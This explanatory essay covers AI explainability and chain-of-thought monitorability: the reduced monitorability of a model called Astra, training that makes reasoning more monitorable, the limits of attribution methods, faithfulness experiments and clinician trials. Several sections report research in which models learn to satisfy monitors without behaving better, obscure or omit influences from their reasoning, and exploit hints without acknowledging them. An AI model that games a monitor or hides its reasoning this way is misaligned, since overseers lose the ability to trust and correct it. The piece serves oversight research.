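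Fortune reported that part of Astra uses a looped design, and that safety experts feared this would make people lose the ability to follow how agents reason sooner. Raschka, in an explanation of looped transformers, treats the claims about Astra's architecture as rumour. If they are true, the design could plausibly have the effect the critics fear, because loops let a model do more steps before it writes. Astra did turn out to do much more without writing.

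According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and was lead author of the 2025 appeal to keep reasoning monitorable, attributes the decline to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card. It is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that its grading of the model put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It does not express the same confidence that architecture does not explain Astra's ability to reason without text, which loops should affect. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues reported that some changes in architecture improve that ability.

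The critics are therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large it was in Astra. Pachocki has said that Astra's serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that any loops are modest. Critics answer that monitorability fell more than a steady rise in intelligence would explain. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop and publishing what each can do without a chain of thought.

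OpenAI's explanation is also the less comforting one, because developers can remove a loop from the next model but will not make it less intelligent. Constantin reports that Pachocki, who also signed the 2025 appeal, has warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored. Looping is the part of that problem that an agreement among developers could address.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers and users want, matters more than the ability to catch it misbehaving. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI's main monitoring system reads the chain of thought along with the actions. If the same kind of system raised these flags, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote less in its chain of thought that a monitor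 would flag.

OpenAI has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This is another kind of monitorability tax, since OpenAI has to pay for a second model to check what the first one writes and does. The company has also said it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI has not said what the limit is. A regulator could ask OpenAI to state it as a monitorability score, with the tests and the length of reasoning fixed in advance.

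### Training a model to be easier to monitor

If ordinary training erodes monitorability, a further stage of training might put some of it back. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from a quantity called mutual information. For a chain of thought C and an output O, it is

I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the chain of thought, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an agent cheats in half of its runs. Before reading the chain of thought, a monitor has one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent cheated. If an ideal reader of the text can always say with 90% confidence whether it did, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text supplied about 0.53 bits.

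Anwar and colleagues show that a monitor can't work if the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output is zero, because the text then carries no information about what the model did. A high value doesn't guarantee success, since the monitor may fail to extract the information. For example, a chain of thought in an unknown code could have high mutual information with the output and still be useless to a hospital's safety officer.

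*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by some of the same researchers, turns the idea into a training method by adding a stage that rewards the model for chains of thought that are informative about its output. This stage needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour and no monitor. Leaving out the monitor matters because a model trained against one can learn to satisfy it without behaving any better, as the agents in OpenAI's earlier paper did.

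The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable. They had trained one to compress its chain of thought, one against a monitor, and one on synthetic documents that changed how it reasoned. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not been altered this way, monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers, and the chain of thought had more influence on the final answer.

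Many developers train only on a model's final output and leave its reasoning alone, hoping that the reasoning will accurately reflect how the model reaches its answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this does not always work. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Such reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem and reports that together they improve on ordinary training without a trade-off, which suggests that part of the monitorability tax is avoidable.

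None of this makes a model depend on its chain of thought, so later training could undo the gain. The method must also be shown to work on models as capable as Astra, whose reasoning became less informative through ordinary development rather than a researcher's deliberate change. Short chains accounted for most of Astra's lost evidence, so a training stage that restored it would probably make the chains longer, and the developer would pay for the extra tokens each time the model was used.

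## Whether explanations are true and help people catch errors

Transparent design is worth its drawbacks only if its explanations are faithful and help people catch errors. An explanation can meet one of these conditions without the other. In one large trial, doctors got little help from explanations that correctly showed a model relying on irrelevant details. Reasoning text that omits some of what influenced a model's output can still help an observer predict what the model will do.

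### Scores for each input

The most common post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one output. A widely used method called SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose a network predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient with neither fever nor low oxygen, 20% for fever alone, 30% for low oxygen alone, and 60% for both.

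| Order | Points added by fever | Points added by low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 | 40 |
| Low oxygen first | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 20 | 30 |

The scores add up to 50, the difference between this patient's risk and the starting risk. Another method, LIME, runs the network on many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Saliency maps score each pixel, in the simplest case by the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in that pixel.

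Attribution methods can rank inputs differently even when the model is simple enough for anyone to read. For example, suppose a model's score is 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. The SHAP values, with a baseline of zero, are 3 and 10, so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in x₁ would move the score more than the same change in x₂, but x₂ contributed more to this score. An auditor who receives only one ranking needs to know whether it measures sensitivity or contribution.

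Retraining can also change a ranking of inputs by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. Suppose two blood tests both measure kidney function and nearly always rise together. One network may rely on the first test, and an equally accurate retrained copy on the second. If the ranking is faithful to each network, it changes after retraining and so isn't stable. If it stays the same, it is unfaithful to one of the networks. If it leaves the two tests unordered, it is incomplete. An auditor of one frozen network doesn't need stability, but a hospital whose supplier retrains its network should expect the explanations to change even if the predictions hardly do.

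### What the scores leave out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more damaging result about SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients. Each method's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so if a model has only one input, that input's score equals the whole difference.

Suppose a loan model uses only income, and its output is 0.7 for one applicant and 0.5 on average. Income's score is then the difference, +0.2. A second model could have the same two values but give this applicant a lower output if her income rose slightly. Income would also score +0.2 in that model, so she can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

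Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with many inputs, if the model is as flexible as an ordinary neural network. For any two ways a model might behave near a given case, some pair of models behaves in those two ways and has identical scores. A test that relies on the scores alone therefore satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the true positive rate and specificity the true negative rate, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

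Networks trained on real data might be easier to explain than the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well explanation methods predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. However, the image test used single pixels, and auditors usually ask about larger areas, such as a ruler beside a mole.

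An auditor can remedy this by running the model many times, for example by moving an applicant's income up and down in twenty small steps and looking at the outputs. This requires only black-box access. With additive models and networks built to be monotonic, the auditor can answer the question without sampling.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

EASA's concept paper gives saliency maps as an example of an acceptable explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such a map depends on the network at all. They first replaced the learned weights with random values, layer by layer from the top, and compared the new maps with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones. Both changes should alter a map that reflects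 what a network has learned.

Gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed when random values replaced the network's learned weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

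Some of these maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A radiologist could easily find such a map convincing, because a good explanation of a tumour diagnosis would also highlight the tumour's outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes the checks depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and the network was trained to respond to only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Results on bird photographs are therefore weak evidence about chest scans, and a supplier should run the checks on its own network with its own kind of image.

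### Reasoning that leaves out a reason

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, its chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, the hint appeared in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its chain of thought included them less than 2% of the time.

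Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful, but faithfulness varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
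| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models' explanations disclosed rule-breaking more often than they disclosed the influence of social pressure. This is reassuring for a company that monitors its agents for misconduct, but less so for a hospital, where a senior doctor's opinion in the notes could sway a diagnosis without appearing in the model's reasoning.

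The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgment was broader. Grading the same text in two ways also gave different results for the professor hint: 53.9% from a language model that judged whether the answer depended on the hint, and 97.3% from a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases. A regulator that asked for a "faithfulness rate" would have to specify the hints and the grading, or companies could choose whichever suited them.

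Catching errors also depends on access to the chain of thought. A rough keyword count found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A doctor who sees only the answer would miss acknowledgments that an auditor could find in the raw chain of thought.

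Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might say "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length still do this, but less often.

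### Text that narrates and text the model needs

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls a model's written reasoning "computation" if the answer depends on it, and "rationalisation" if the answer was already determined before the reasoning was written. Researchers can look for the difference by removing or altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Even if it does, the reasoning may omit something else that affected the answer.

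In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large open models partway through their reasoning. They used three methods: a probe on the model's activations, a prompt that made the model answer immediately, and a second model that read the text so far. On a general-knowledge test, the probe and the forced answer were often right near the start, long before the second model could predict the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates.

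Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy. The gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so some of that model's text was probably narration even on hard questions. Stopping a model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy, so developers have a financial reason to remove narration.

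Supporters of readable reasoning put most of their trust in text that the model needs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that even this text can omit an important influence. They had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about each patient. They kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing first. They then removed one fact at a time, generated a thousand or more chains of thought with and without it, and calculated

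minimum share influenced = (correct rate with the fact − correct rate without it) / correct rate with the fact

If the model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, sex influenced at least 10/50 = 20% of the correct answers. In the experiment, this minimum averaged 19% for sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its chains of thought.

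The model might have written out its reasoning without using the patient's sex, then applied it only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought written without the fact being tested and inserted that fact at the point where the model settled on an answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence apparently came from small changes to the written reasoning, none of which mentioned the fact that caused them.

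Bürger and colleagues studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. They expect a model's text to reliably reveal a factor's influence when that factor needs many consecutive steps of its own, but they have not tested this. A slight bias about a patient's sex is less likely to need such steps than a long plan is, so limiting opaque serial depth gives little protection against biased decisions.

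### Imperfect explanations that still help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its next. For example, a model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer, also an AI model, then had to predict the answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues calculated

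gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, it closes 9 of the 30 points between 70% and perfect accuracy, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests they contained some information about the model that the other models lacked. The results held when the observers read chains of thought instead.

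Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should hit four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

An auditor with thousands of explanations can use them to decide which behaviours to test, even if some are misleading. An accident investigator may have only one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading.

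### People who use explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated prices in New York. Everyone given a model got the same predictions, but some could see how it calculated them, as a weighted sum of its inputs, while others saw a black box. The model used either two inputs or eight.

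People who saw the clear two-input model were the best at guessing what their model would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people with a black box did.

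A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. The extra detail had probably distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, so the result may not apply to experts.

In a 2023 trial, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. Each clinician then saw three cases with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the advice.

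| Advice | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two points of the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians still failed to use this evidence of bias.

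Reviews find that explanations have modest benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that explanations add little benefit beyond AI advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

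*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, reports more favourable results. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by a larger margin in studies where the AI gave explanations. But those studies may differ from the others in many other ways, and the analysis does not find that people and AI together generally outperform the better of the two working alone.

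*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that tested the effects of AI advice and its explanation separately. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with both the advice and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

Explanations have done better in some text tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive writing, and found that all three types of explanation improved their accuracy. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that people who had misread a radiology report sometimes corrected themselves after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. In Bogani and colleagues' fraud experiment, people caught more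 of the model's errors when they could see its concepts. Explanations may work better for text because readers can check highlighted words themselves, whereas interpreting a patch of colour on an X-ray takes expertise.

A trial in which the AI is never wrong can also give a false impression of safety. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice. A clinician who agreed with all of it would have scored perfectly, so the improvement is not evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

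### Seconds for the operator, weeks for the auditor

Nearly all of these experiments put people in the operator's position, but an auditor has weeks to work, can examine thousands of cases and can rerun the model.

An explanation that doesn't help an operator catch errors can still help an auditor. A clinician who saw three biased cases had little chance of noticing a pattern. Suppose an auditor collected heat maps for 1,000 older patients and found the bones highlighted in 600 of them. The auditor could use the heat maps to decide what to test, then get evidence by altering the bones in those 600 images, leaving the lungs unchanged and counting how many diagnoses changed.

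There is much less research on auditors. Caruana and colleagues' case study of a pneumonia model shows that experts with time can find dangerous patterns in readable graphs, but it had no comparison group. In auditing games, explanation tools sometimes helped auditors find planted faults and sometimes misled them.

### What follows for the five views

The apartment experiments weaken the argument that operators should see the whole model while they work. They do not undermine the main reason for building readable models, because an auditor who read the list of weights could have questioned the weight of $350,000 per bathroom before anyone used the model. The auditor's file could contain the full list of weights while the operator sees a short warning.

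The note that marked unusual apartments worked roughly like a run-time monitor that detects inputs outside a network's intended range. Supporters of verification can therefore cite evidence that such warnings help people, even without explaining the network's reasoning. Such a warning would not have helped with Jabbour's biased model if the older patients were within the intended range.

The evidence supports using a model's written reasoning to look for plans and choose further tests, but not storing it as a complete record of the model's reasons, which the highest level of the IEEE draft requires. One argument for inspecting the network instead is that a probe often found the answer before it appeared in the text. But people who inspect the network also need to confirm their explanations by changing the network or its inputs, because attribution scores and heat maps can be convincing but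 wrong.

The human experiments most strongly support relying on tested behaviour. They show that the person and the machine need testing together, with some of the machine's advice deliberately wrong. Clinicians with the biased model did worse than they had with no AI, so a log showing that a nurse approved an insulin dose is poor evidence that she would have caught a wrong one.
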